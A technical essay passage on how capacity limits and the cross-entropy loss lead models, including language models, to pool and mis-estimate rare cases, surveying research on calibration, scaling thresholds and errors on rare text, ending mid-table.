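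Suppose two chemicals, A and B, are each present in 10% of batches, independently. The risk of an explosion is 0.1% unless both are present, when it is 50%. A logistic regression has one weight for A and one for B but nothing for the combination. Its best fit is:

| Batch | Share of batches | True risk | Forecast | Explosions per 10,000 batches | Forecast explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0.1% | 0.011% | 8.1 | 0.9 |
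| A only | 9% | 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B only | 9% | 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Both | 1% | 50% | 42.8% | 50.0 | 42.8 |

The model predicts the right total number of explosions for all batches, for batches with A and for batches with B. Its forecast is still off by 7.2 explosions in every row, too low when both chemicals or neither is present and too high when only one is, which is exactly the pattern of the missing combination. The model only slightly underestimates the risk of the dangerous batches. The largest proportional underestimate, by a factor of nine, is for the most common and safest batches, because the slopes that raise the forecast when both chemicals are present lower it when neither is. Knowing which distinction a model lacks is therefore enough to predict the pattern of its errors, but that pattern can differ from the one that simple pooling produces.

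The first-order condition holds wherever the gradient is zero, including at local minima. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives a stronger result. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which minimizes cross-entropy on the sample, converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) identify this limit as the best fit under forward KL. The result requires a unique minimum and some regularity conditions. Neural networks don't have a unique minimum in their parameters, because swapping two internal units changes the weights but not the forecasts.

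White's limit may or may not give the right value for a particular quantity. Shalizi notes in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards* that a wrong model can still match some aspects of the data, such as averages. The example in the lecture notes is a fitted exponential distribution. Its only parameter sets the mean, so the best fit has the right mean whatever the true shape, but its tail can be far off. If flood damage exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x/2)³, the mean is 1 and the best exponential fit has an excess loss of 0.07 nats. The true probability of damage above 20 is 1 in 1,331, but under the fitted model it is 1 in 485 million.

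### The words a language model cannot separate

The last layer of a language model, for example, stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary and scores each token by comparing its vector with the network's summary of the context. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the layer cannot produce every possible distribution. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

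*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) applies the first-order condition to this problem. If the model's summary of the context is the best one possible, its errors must leave the probability-weighted average of the token vectors the same as under the true distribution. In the paper's toy example, which has three tokens with one-dimensional vectors, the model gives the tokens probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. True probabilities of 0%, 70% and 30% would lead to almost exactly the same output, so the model could be giving a third of its probability to a token that never occurs. If each token's true probability is also less than about twice the model's, the second and third tokens must both have true probabilities above zero.

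Finlayson and colleagues used this reasoning to filter GPT-2's output, rejecting tokens that might have a true probability of zero. In one comparison, people preferred the resulting text 43% of the time and a standard filter's text 38% of the time, with the rest ties. An automatic measure of text quality improved as they added more of the constraints from the last layer. These results are modest evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors, but the argument depends on the rest of the network being perfect.

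A trained model may still fail to learn distinctions that its last layer could express. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that 95–99% of the training signal is lost during backpropagation through that layer, which can make even trivial patterns hard to learn when the vocabulary is large.

Standard models also lack a single parameter that could sharpen or flatten the distribution over whole passages. If they had one, their loss on human text would equal the entropy of their generated text at the optimum, by the same kind of derivative as above. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares these two quantities and finds that the models' entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer. Among models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated this error at a similar rate to the smaller ones. Cao and colleagues prove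 that a correction could reduce the entropy without increasing the loss, given a way to predict how uncertain the rest of the passage will be. The models appear unable to tell passages apart by that future uncertainty.

### Rare cases reduced to their average

*Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Owen, 2007) studies logistic regression when the number of rare cases stays fixed and the number of common cases grows without limit. The constant term falls toward minus infinity, as it should when the event becomes ever rarer, but the slopes usually settle at finite values that depend on the rare cases only through their average features.

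The first-order condition shows why. Splitting it into rare cases (y = 1) and common cases (y = 0) gives

Σ over rare cases of (1 − q)x = Σ over common cases of qx.

As the event becomes rarer, q approaches zero everywhere, and the left side becomes the unweighted sum of the rare cases' features. Any two sets of rare cases with the same number and the same average then lead to the same fit. Owen's theorem requires that the common cases not have very heavy tails and that they surround the rare cases' average, so that it lies strictly inside their range. In an example with extremely heavy tails, the slope shrinks to zero, so the model ignores the feature. When the average lies outside the common cases' range, the slope can grow without limit.

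Owen checked the result on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a biological target. Replacing all 608 with a single compound at their average changed the constant term a great deal but hardly affected the ranking, and the scores from the two fits had a correlation above 0.9998. So the effect does not need an infinite imbalance, since about 2% of the compounds here were active.

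The average can badly misrepresent rare cases that come in several kinds. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and legitimate payments follow a bell curve on some scale of size, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of the frauds, 80% are large purchases centered at +3 and 20% are small test charges centered at −3. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average fraud is at 1.8, and Owen's formula for a bell curve gives a slope of 1.8.

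| Payment size | True risk of fraud | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1.4% | 0.44% |
| −3 | 0.36% | 0.000009% |

The forecast is about 3 times too low for the large payments and 40,000 times too low for the small ones. The forecast risk is even some 220 times lower for a payment at −3 than for an ordinary payment at 0. Complete pooling would have given every payment a forecast of one in 10,000, which is only 36 times too low at −3. If the two kinds of fraud had been equally common, their average would have been 0, the slope would also have been 0, and the model would have pooled everything.

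Owen expects logistic regression to work better when the rare cases form one tight cluster, and suggests fitting a separate regression to each cluster when there are several. The result does not hold for every learning method. Classification trees, for example, usually change a lot when you replace the rare cases with their average. A neural network usually ends in something like a logistic regression, but on learned features, one of which could be high for both kinds of fraud. Owen's theorem takes the features as given, so it applies to a network only to the extent that the network fails to learn such a feature.

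### When does lower loss bring calibration in every group?

The logistic regression on chemicals A and B isn't calibrated, since batches with a forecast of 0.9% explode 0.1% of the time. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a starker example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Two equally common classes are spread evenly, one from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated, even though logistic regression could forecast 50% everywhere and be calibrated.

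A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss can't be lowered by replacing a forecast value with another wherever it occurs. For example, if events forecast at 0.9% happen only 0.1% of the time, changing every 0.9% forecast to 0.1% would lower the loss. Logistic regression can't do this without changing its other forecasts. A deep network could probably do it with a few extra layers, which may be why large networks trained on abundant data are often well calibrated.

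A model can be calibrated over all cases and still pool situations with different risks, so multicalibration, a stronger property, matters more here. It requires calibration over many overlapping groups at once. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider every group that a small network with k nodes can pick out. They ask whether minimizing the loss of a larger network with n nodes, including cross-entropy loss, makes the larger network's forecasts right on average in each group.

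1. Let β be the average of the error y − q over all cases, counting only those in the group. Adding the small network's output to the large network's score, with a suitable weight, lowers the loss by at least 2β² nats.
2. The combined network has about n + k nodes. If β is large, networks of that size can therefore do noticeably better than the present one.
3. A forecast of 50% for everything has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and no network can have a loss below zero. As n grows, the best achievable loss can make only a limited number of large drops.
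4. At every size not followed by such a drop, a network with nearly the lowest loss for its size must have a small β for every group.

The precise bound is |β| ≤ √((α + ε)/2), where ε is how far the network's loss exceeds the lowest possible for its size. The tolerance α can be any positive number, and the bound holds for all but 0.69(k + 1)/α network sizes. It holds even if the network's predictions are far from the true probabilities. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network close to the lowest loss for its size, and it does not show that ordinary training finds such a network.

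The general bound is weak for small groups, because β is the average error within the group times the group's share of all cases. In the accident example, the dangerous contexts have an average error of about 0.5 and a share of 0.001, so β is only 0.0005. To rule out an error that small, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷, which allows up to 1.4 million exceptional sizes for every node in the small network. With a detector of 1,000 nodes, the theorem would not rule out this error for networks smaller than about a billion nodes.

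That is too pessimistic for this example, because the 2β² in the first step is a worst-case figure. Separating the dangerous contexts actually saves 0.0033 nats. With that saving, the same counting argument leaves at most about 210 exceptional sizes per node of the detector, or roughly 210,000 in all. But if the accident requests are only one in 10,000 of the model's predictions, the saving is 10,000 times smaller and the count 10,000 times larger. So how well loss minimization protects a group depends on how much loss the group accounts for and how large a network is needed to recognize it.

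Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that low loss automatically makes a model fair. Groups that the input does not identify get no protection, and smaller groups get less than larger ones. They knew of no experiments measuring multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

### Noise that pushes most forecasts down

Random noise in the forecasts can also make errors more common in one direction. The following calculation is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published source. Suppose an event has a small true risk d, the logarithm of the model's forecast q carries normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and training can shift the forecasts up or down but cannot remove the noise. Interference between unrelated features that share a network's internal units might cause this kind of noise.

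For small risks the expected loss is about q − d ln q. Let m be the median forecast. The noise leaves the average of ln q at ln m, but it raises the average of q to m exp(s²/2), because an upward error of a given factor adds more than a downward one subtracts. The average loss is then

m exp(s²/2) − d ln m,

which is lowest at m = d exp(−s²/2). The mean forecast equals d, so the model is right on average, but the median forecast is too low by a factor of exp(s²/2).

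| Noise s | Median forecast too low by | Share of forecasts that are too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1-fold | 60% |
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 69% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 84% |
| 3 | 90-fold | 93% |

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes large overestimates of a rare event's probability, so the best fit lowers all the forecasts to make such overestimates less frequent. At s = 2, the noise adds about 2d nats to the loss, where d is the event's probability. For a one-in-a-million event, that is about two millionths of a nat.

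This result requires the noise to enter after the last step that training can adjust, because a model that could relabel its outputs would pull its extreme forecasts back toward d. If the noise is in the evidence instead, the pattern reverses. For example, if the logarithm of the true risk, given the available evidence, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the best forecast is the average risk. The true risk is below that forecast in 84% of cases, and the median true risk is 7.4 times lower than the forecast. Most forecasts are then too high and a few are far too low, as in the pooling example. Checking calibration can distinguish the two kinds of noise, because forecasts based on noisy evidence can be perfectly calibrated, while noise in the output makes the highest forecasts too high and the lowest too low.

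Output noise also makes a model overstate danger when harm is nearly certain. The chance of a safe outcome is then small, and the best fit sets most forecasts of it too low. Rare harmless cases among dangerous neighbours can therefore look too risky both because the model gives them their neighbours' high average risk and because noise lowers its typical estimate of the chance of a safe outcome.

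## Which distinctions does a limited model learn first, and which does it drop?

A model with limited capacity reaches its lowest loss by learning the distinctions that save the most loss for the room they take up, and pooling the rest. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of fixed size picks the items worth most for the space they need. The value of telling two kinds of context apart is

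(how often the distinction matters) × (nats it saves each time) ÷ (bits of capacity it uses).

If the model can store any fraction of a distinction, the best strategy is to store distinctions in descending order of this value until capacity runs out.

Suppose a minor politician's birthplace could be any of 200 cities. Storing it takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and reduces the loss by ln 200, or 5.3 nats, each time the model has to predict it. If that happens once in 10 million predictions, the average reduction is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per prediction. In the earlier accident example, separating the dangerous requests from the safe ones reduced the loss by 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per prediction. If recognizing the dangerous requests takes 10,000 bits, the same capacity could store 1,300 such birthplaces, which together would reduce the loss by about 2,000 times as much.

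Neither this calculation nor the loss includes the harm an accident would do. Harm can still indirectly affect what the model learns, because the formula uses frequency in the training data, and people write far more about plane crashes than about safe landings. This indirect effect is absent for hazards that people have written little about.

The value per bit of storing a plain fact depends only on how often the fact comes up, because a fact with more possible answers takes more bits to store and saves more nats of loss in the same proportion.

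### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models divide their capacity between two sources of text. They invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts as short biographies, changing the wording and sentence order each time a biography appeared, and mixed them into ordinary web text. After training, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used the design of Pythia, a family of openly published transformers.

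With the mixture fixed, small models answered almost nothing correctly. Above a certain size, accuracy climbed quickly to more than 60%, and the more biographies the mixture contained, the smaller the size at which this happened. Changing the mixture for a model of fixed size had a similar effect. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies gave these results, averaged over three runs:

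| Biographies as a share of training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then jumped to about 80% at 40%.

More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero. The 410-million-parameter model did no better after seeing each biography about 200 times.

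The small model had room for the biographies. It answered 87% of the questions correctly when biographies made up 80% of the text, but 0.5% when they made up 20%, even though it then trained four times as long and so saw each biography equally often. Accuracy fell because, at the lower share, the model could reduce its loss more by using its capacity on patterns in the extra web text.

Random guessing among the possible answers would score 0.44%, so the models below the threshold were guessing. A 410-million-parameter model that saw no biographies scored zero, while one trained on data that was 10% biographies scored 0.39%. The second model had apparently learned what kind of answer each question needs, but not which answer belongs to which person. This is pooling, and it is the best a model can do without storing the individuals when facts are spread evenly over the possible answers.

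### Why learning starts so suddenly

Let F(M) be the lowest loss on web text that a model can reach with M bits of capacity. The first bits capture the most useful patterns, so each further bit saves less, and the saving from one more bit, −F′(M), falls as M grows. The biographies behave differently. Every fact in them comes up equally often, with probability p on each biography prediction, so every bit spent on them saves the same amount until the model has stored them all. If biographies make up a share r of the training text, they become worth learning only when

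rp > (1 − r)(−F′(M)).

A model too small to meet this condition does best by storing no biographies. Once a model is large enough, it should use every additional bit of capacity for biographies until it has stored them all, which explains the sudden rise in accuracy. Gu and colleagues prove this for a learner that makes the best possible use of its capacity, assuming the two sources of text share no information.

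The condition also predicts how the threshold frequency changes with model size. Loss on web text usually falls as a power of model size, F(M) = C + AM^(−α), which gives −F′(M) = αAM^(−α−1). The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is then proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this by training models on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies and finding the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was proportional to 1/M^1.15. Their separate measurement of how loss on web text falls with model size predicted an exponent of 1.28. With these exponents, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer.

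The same pattern appears, less cleanly, in models that Gu and colleagues did not train. They tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions, and used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages as a proxy for how often each fact occurs in training text. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, and the relation was roughly a power law. It held across 30 models, with a lot of scatter. Gu and colleagues used it to estimate GPT-4's size at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

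Skills can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical web pages. Models learned the task only when they were large enough and the examples made up a large enough share of the training data. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists of numbers, and one 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 of them, so it must have learned a procedure.

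The evidence is weaker for larger models. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained those models on only two billion and one billion tokens, respectively. Models that large are unlikely to have run out of capacity after so little text, and slow learning could produce a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in real text because it mixes facts and skills of very different difficulty, even if each fact has its own threshold.

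### How training drops a rare task

A theory of the best possible learner doesn't explain how ordinary training arrives at the same choices. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this in small networks that learn many tasks at once. Each task has several features, which differ in strength, meaning how much of the answer they explain. Huang and colleagues prove that a network with room for N features has the lowest loss when it keeps the N with the largest product of task frequency and feature strength. The networks minimize squared error instead of cross-entropy, but the rule is the knapsack rule with items of equal size.

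In one experiment, narrow networks trained on 32 tasks with very unequal frequencies failed on the rare tasks, although each network could have represented a solution to any one of them. Training ten times longer did not lower the loss.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then showed many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. The narrow networks learned part of the task from each batch, but training on the common tasks overwrote it before the next one. The wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it. A wide network can fit the common tasks almost perfectly, after which they produce only small weight updates that don't overwrite the rare task. A narrow network always has room to improve on the common tasks, so training on them keeps changing its weights. It retains a rare feature only if that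 feature's frequency times its strength exceeds the same product for the least valuable common feature it represents.

Huang and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, after inserting new tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their updates for different tasks interfered less. This makes it harder to separate the effects of capacity and optimization. In the narrow networks, the solution with the lowest loss omits the rare task, and interference during training leads the network to that solution. Longer training on the same mixture is therefore unlikely to bring the task back.

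### Uncertain contexts need more room

The text "2 + 2 =" has one right continuation, while a story can continue in dozens of ways after "she opened the door and saw". *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a distribution spread evenly over k tokens takes about k times as much capacity to store as a single answer.

They derive this for the last layer of a language model, which uses hd weights to turn an h-dimensional summary of the context into scores for d tokens. Suppose the layer must store n contexts, each with a random summary vector and k equally likely next tokens.

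1. A simple way to store a context is to add a pattern to the weights that raises the scores of its k tokens when its summary vector appears.
2. The vectors of different contexts overlap slightly, so every stored context also disturbs the scores in all the others. Each one raises k of the d tokens, and the disturbance to a typical score has a variance of about nk/(hd).
3. The layer can pick out the right tokens as long as this noise is small compared with the signal, which has a fixed size. That allows n to be about hd/k, apart from logarithmic factors.
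4. No other choice of weights can do much better. The number of possible ways to assign k tokens to each of n contexts grows much faster with n than the number of different rankings that hd weights can produce.

Trained layers lost somewhat less capacity as the number of likely tokens per context, k, grew. The number of contexts that a layer with 128 dimensions and 128 tokens could store fell as k to the power −0.77, so doubling k cut it by a factor of 1.7. The layer could store 1,028 contexts with four likely tokens each, but only 385 with 16.

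Zucchet and colleagues trained a layer on equal numbers of contexts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 likely tokens. When the amount to store was near or above the layer's capacity, the layer still learned the contexts with few likely tokens, but the loss on the most ambiguous ones levelled off at a high value.

This is the order the knapsack rule predicts. With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, storing a single right answer takes 8 bits and saves 8 bits of loss each time the context occurs. Storing which 32 tokens are possible takes about 135 bits, because there are about 2^135 ways to choose them, and saves only 3 bits each time. The ambiguous context would have to occur 45 times as often to save as much loss per bit stored. With the penalty measured in the trained layers, the factor is about 38 instead.

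Ambiguity also slows learning. Early in training, the excess loss on a context falls at a rate proportional to 1/k. Even with unlimited capacity, the estimation error on a context seen m times would scale as k/m, because the model must estimate k probabilities from m observations. A context that is both rare and open-ended therefore has a low value per bit and provides few examples, even though the model needs more examples to learn it than it would for a predictable context.

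Many questions about danger are highly ambiguous, such as what will happen after an unfamiliar fault in a power station. Zucchet and colleagues measure ambiguity by the exponential of the entropy, which is never more than 2 for a yes-or-no question and is only 1.06 if the event has a probability of 1%. A model may therefore need little capacity to store the chance that something goes wrong, even when storing the ways it could go wrong takes a lot. Either way, it still needs capacity to recognize the situation.

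Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on whole language models using generated text in which each word depends only on the two before it. They set the probabilities from word counts in a collection of simple stories, so they knew the true probabilities in all 1.1 million contexts. A transformer with four million parameters was less accurate in rarer contexts and, among contexts of equal frequency, in more ambiguous ones. It consistently gave too much probability to words that never follow the context, which in ambiguous contexts left too little in total for the words that can. Increasing the model's size improved accuracy about equally at every level of ambiguity. Widening only the vector that feeds the last layer, or training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words, helped mainly in ambiguous contexts.

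The true probabilities of natural text are unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues compared OLMo-2 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, with the 13-billion-parameter version. They estimated how common each context was by counting other contexts that the larger model represented similarly. Among contexts of similar frequency, the two models' predictions differed more when the larger model spread its probability over more tokens, with correlations of up to 0.61. A seven-billion-parameter version matched the largest model more closely than the 1B model did, and the improvement was greatest in common contexts with few likely continuations.

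These results are suggestive, but the larger model is an imperfect substitute for the truth, and the frequency estimate is least reliable for rare contexts. Zucchet and colleagues could check the estimate on the artificial text, where its rank correlation with the true frequency was 0.92 across all positions. The correlation fell to 0.24 when every distinct context counted equally, which gave rare contexts more influence.

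Some rare contexts were also easy to predict. In one group that both models predicted almost identically, 61% of the tokens had already followed the same word earlier in the passage, compared with 11% elsewhere. A model that has learned to copy from earlier text can predict these tokens without storing anything about the particular context.

### Smooth curves made of many small steps

The measured loss of language models falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can happen even if a limited model works down a ranked list of distinctions, which should make its average loss fall in many small steps as it grows.

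They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most useful ones first. If the kth quantum matters on a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and each saves the same loss when it matters, then the excess loss of a model with the first n quanta is the sum of everything after n:

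Σ over k > n of 1/k^(α+1) ≈ 1/(αn^α), apart from a constant.

If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls as model size to the power −α. This is the knapsack account with items of equal size, so frequency alone determines the order in which the model learns them.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. As the networks grew, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each task stayed high until the networks reached a certain size, then dropped. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, most frequent first. This order was less regular when network size varied than when the amount of data varied, possibly because the random starting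 weights affect which tasks a network learns.

The quantization model fits real language less well. Across Pythia models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, some tokens became predictable at one particular model size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. The quantization model's account of which quanta fit into a network is therefore better supported than its account of when the network learns them.

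Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such steps in models of up to six billion parameters. They tracked the loss on individual tokens, each at a fixed place in a fixed text, through more than 110 training runs. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the curve's midpoint the token's learning time. A given token's loss dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends mostly on the token.

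Models learn most tokens early in training and progressively fewer later, in a long tail that roughly follows a power law. To test whether this tail explains the average loss curve, Wang and colleagues gave every token the same average drop in loss, placed each drop at the token's own learning time and added them up. The sum closely matched the measured rate at which the average loss falls. When they instead trained a model on arithmetic problems with evenly spread difficulty, the average loss fell almost in a straight line, and the model learned the short problems before the long ones.

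The tokens that models learn late are the ones the knapsack account would rank last. Models learn rarer tokens later, and also tokens they can predict only from text a long way back. The group they learn last needs more than 256 tokens of context. They learn ordinary prose early and code last. If few documents contain a hazard that shows only when a reader combines two details on different pages, a model would learn it late, both because it is rare and because it depends on distant text.

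Fitting an S-shaped curve to a token's loss captures the largest drop and smooths over smaller ones. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes. A smaller model might also still learn a token that is learned late in training. To study model size, Wang and colleagues trained 60 models with about 400 million to six billion parameters, but on only 10 billion tokens each. The larger models may have predicted more tokens because they could store more, or because they learned faster from the same text.

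### Does the ranking still matter for frontier models?

The largest models can store far more than those in the controlled experiments, but there is a very long tail of rare distinctions to store. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means that making a model ten times larger removes only about 17% of its excess loss. The remaining 83% comes from distinctions that are still too rare to be worth storing. Gu and colleagues' exponents also imply that a model would have to be about 200 to 400 times larger to learn a fact 1,000 times rarer than the rarest it can learn now.

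Evidence from larger models mostly supports a frequency cut-off that falls as models grow. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 factual questions, sorted into seven levels by how obscure their subjects are, and finds that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. Its explanation is that each model stores facts above a certain frequency and lacks those below it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall of academic references also depends on model size and topic frequency, with rare topics failing first. That study compares existing models, so it cannot show that frequency is the cause. The controlled experiments of Gu and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues provide evidence that it is, but for much smaller models.

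Some skills appear only in fairly large models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks how the four sizes of OLMo-2 (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B parameters) answer questions that compare two entities over the course of training. The 1B and 7B models never learned the task and kept using a shortcut based on the entities' positions. The 13B model learned it after about a trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. A model that lacks a distinction may therefore make errors that follow a simple rule, unlike the random guesses about the biographies.

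Zucchet and colleagues point out, however, that similarities between contexts let a model predict rare ones through mechanisms it learned elsewhere, as with copying. Rare situations therefore do not all compete for space as separate items. A general rule of chemistry might cover thousands of hazards, each too rare to be worth storing alone. In the knapsack formula, the rule's frequency is the sum of the hazards' frequencies, and a large model could learn it easily. Models that look facts up in outside documents do not have to store them.

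Very large models may also miss rare facts because the training text contains too few examples of them, which extra capacity alone would not fix. Changing the training mixture can help even when model size is fixed. Gu and colleagues raised accuracy by including fewer biographies and showing each more often, or by restating the biographies more briefly.

Rarity alone is therefore a poor predictor of which distinctions a frontier model will miss. The model is most likely to miss rare distinctions that no general rule covers, and exceptions to a rule may be the most dangerous of these. Suppose a compound belongs to a family of harmless chemicals but explodes when it dries out. A model that has learned the rule but not the exception will predict that the compound is safe, and correcting that prediction would reduce the loss very little, no matter how many people the explosion could kill.

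## What do experiments show about language models' errors on rare text?

We don't know the true probability of an English sentence, so we can't check directly whether a language model underestimates the rare ones. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by building a language whose probabilities they could compute. The models they trained on it underestimated the probability of its sentences, especially the rarest ones, and overestimated the probability of scrambled text. Later experiments suggest that making a model larger mostly helps it with common words, while some design changes help far more with rare ones.

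### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues trained a GPT-2-medium model, a transformer with about 350 million parameters, on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They then used this model to define the language, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence it could generate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The sentence "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of about one in 36 million, and "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis" about one in 10¹⁸.

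They sampled a million sentences from this language, trained new models on them from scratch, and measured the error on 500,000 further sentences:

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

Here p_L is the true probability and p_M is the new model's estimate, so a negative error is an underestimate. The new models were GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. All three underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the underestimates were larger for sentences with lower true probability.

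Any imperfect model must underestimate the probability of real sentences on average, because the mean error over sentences drawn from the language equals minus the forward KL divergence, and that divergence is positive unless the model is perfect. But the mathematics doesn't require the rarest sentences to be underestimated most. Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors add up over many tokens, but the errors on long sentences were larger than this would explain.

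LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by making up to 30 random edits to each test sentence (swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens) and scoring all 15 million results. GPT-2-medium underestimated rare sentences that came straight from the language, but overestimated heavily edited strings that were just as rare. It also overestimated random strings of tokens. The missing probability therefore went to malformed text, not to common sentences. One would expect this, because forward KL penalizes nonsense only indirectly. A model like this can put plenty of probability on unlikely text in total and still put too little on the unlikely text that really occurs.

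LeBrun and colleagues also made sharper and flatter versions of the language. Models did worse on the sharper versions, even though, within a single language, uncertain contexts take more capacity to store. A sharper language gives unusual strings less probability, so a model that spreads its probability too evenly is further from the true distribution.

### Too small a model, or too little data?

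GPT-2-medium had the same architecture as the model that generated the language it was learning. With that model's weights and a rescaling of the final scores, it could have reproduced the language almost exactly. It was therefore not capacity-limited in the strict sense, and its errors must have come from too few sentences or imperfect training.

The model's progress during training suggests that its errors came from having too few sentences to learn from. After about five passes through the million training sentences, its error on them had fallen almost to zero, for rare and common sentences alike. It still made errors on new sentences, and the gap in error between rare and common ones hardly changed. GPT-2-medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2-small, but its advantage was mostly within the margin of error.

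LeBrun and colleagues then trained models on 30 million sentences, in 60 rounds of 500,000 fresh sentences each. They also tried models pretrained on a large amount of real web text. The table gives the average perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 1 million sentences | 26.66 |
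| GPT-2-medium | 1 million sentences | 25.42 |
| GPT-2-medium | 30 million sentences | 21.60 |
| GPT-2-large | 30 million sentences | 21.32 |
| GPT-2-small | web text, then 1 million sentences | 21.02 |
| GPT-2-medium | web text, then 1 million sentences | 20.87 |
| GPT-2-large | web text, then 1 million sentences | 20.90 |

Training on thirty times as much data lowered GPT-2-medium's perplexity by 15%. Moving to the next larger model never lowered perplexity by more than 5%, and made almost no difference for models pretrained on web text. Even those pretrained models underestimated the probability of most sentences, especially the rarest ones.

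During training on 30 million sentences, the model's underestimates shrank at first and then seemed to level off. This plateau may not be real, because the last of the 60 rounds added less than 2% to the data the model had seen, so an error that was still falling slowly would also have looked flat. A true plateau would mean that too little data was not the only problem and, if the network could represent the language, that training had stalled.

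The experiment provides little evidence about capacity errors on real text. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that a language generated by a transformer probably has less structure than English and is easier for another transformer to learn. A model may therefore be large enough to learn the artificial language but too small to learn English.

### Larger models gain mostly on common words

The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) measured the loss of these models and of OLMo-2 on the 2,500 most common and the 10,000 rarest words in a list of 333,333 that Google had counted on the web.

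| Model | Loss on common words | Loss on rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3.01 | 4.99 |
| Pythia 7B | 2.55 | 4.93 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.60 | 4.27 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.20 | 4.19 |

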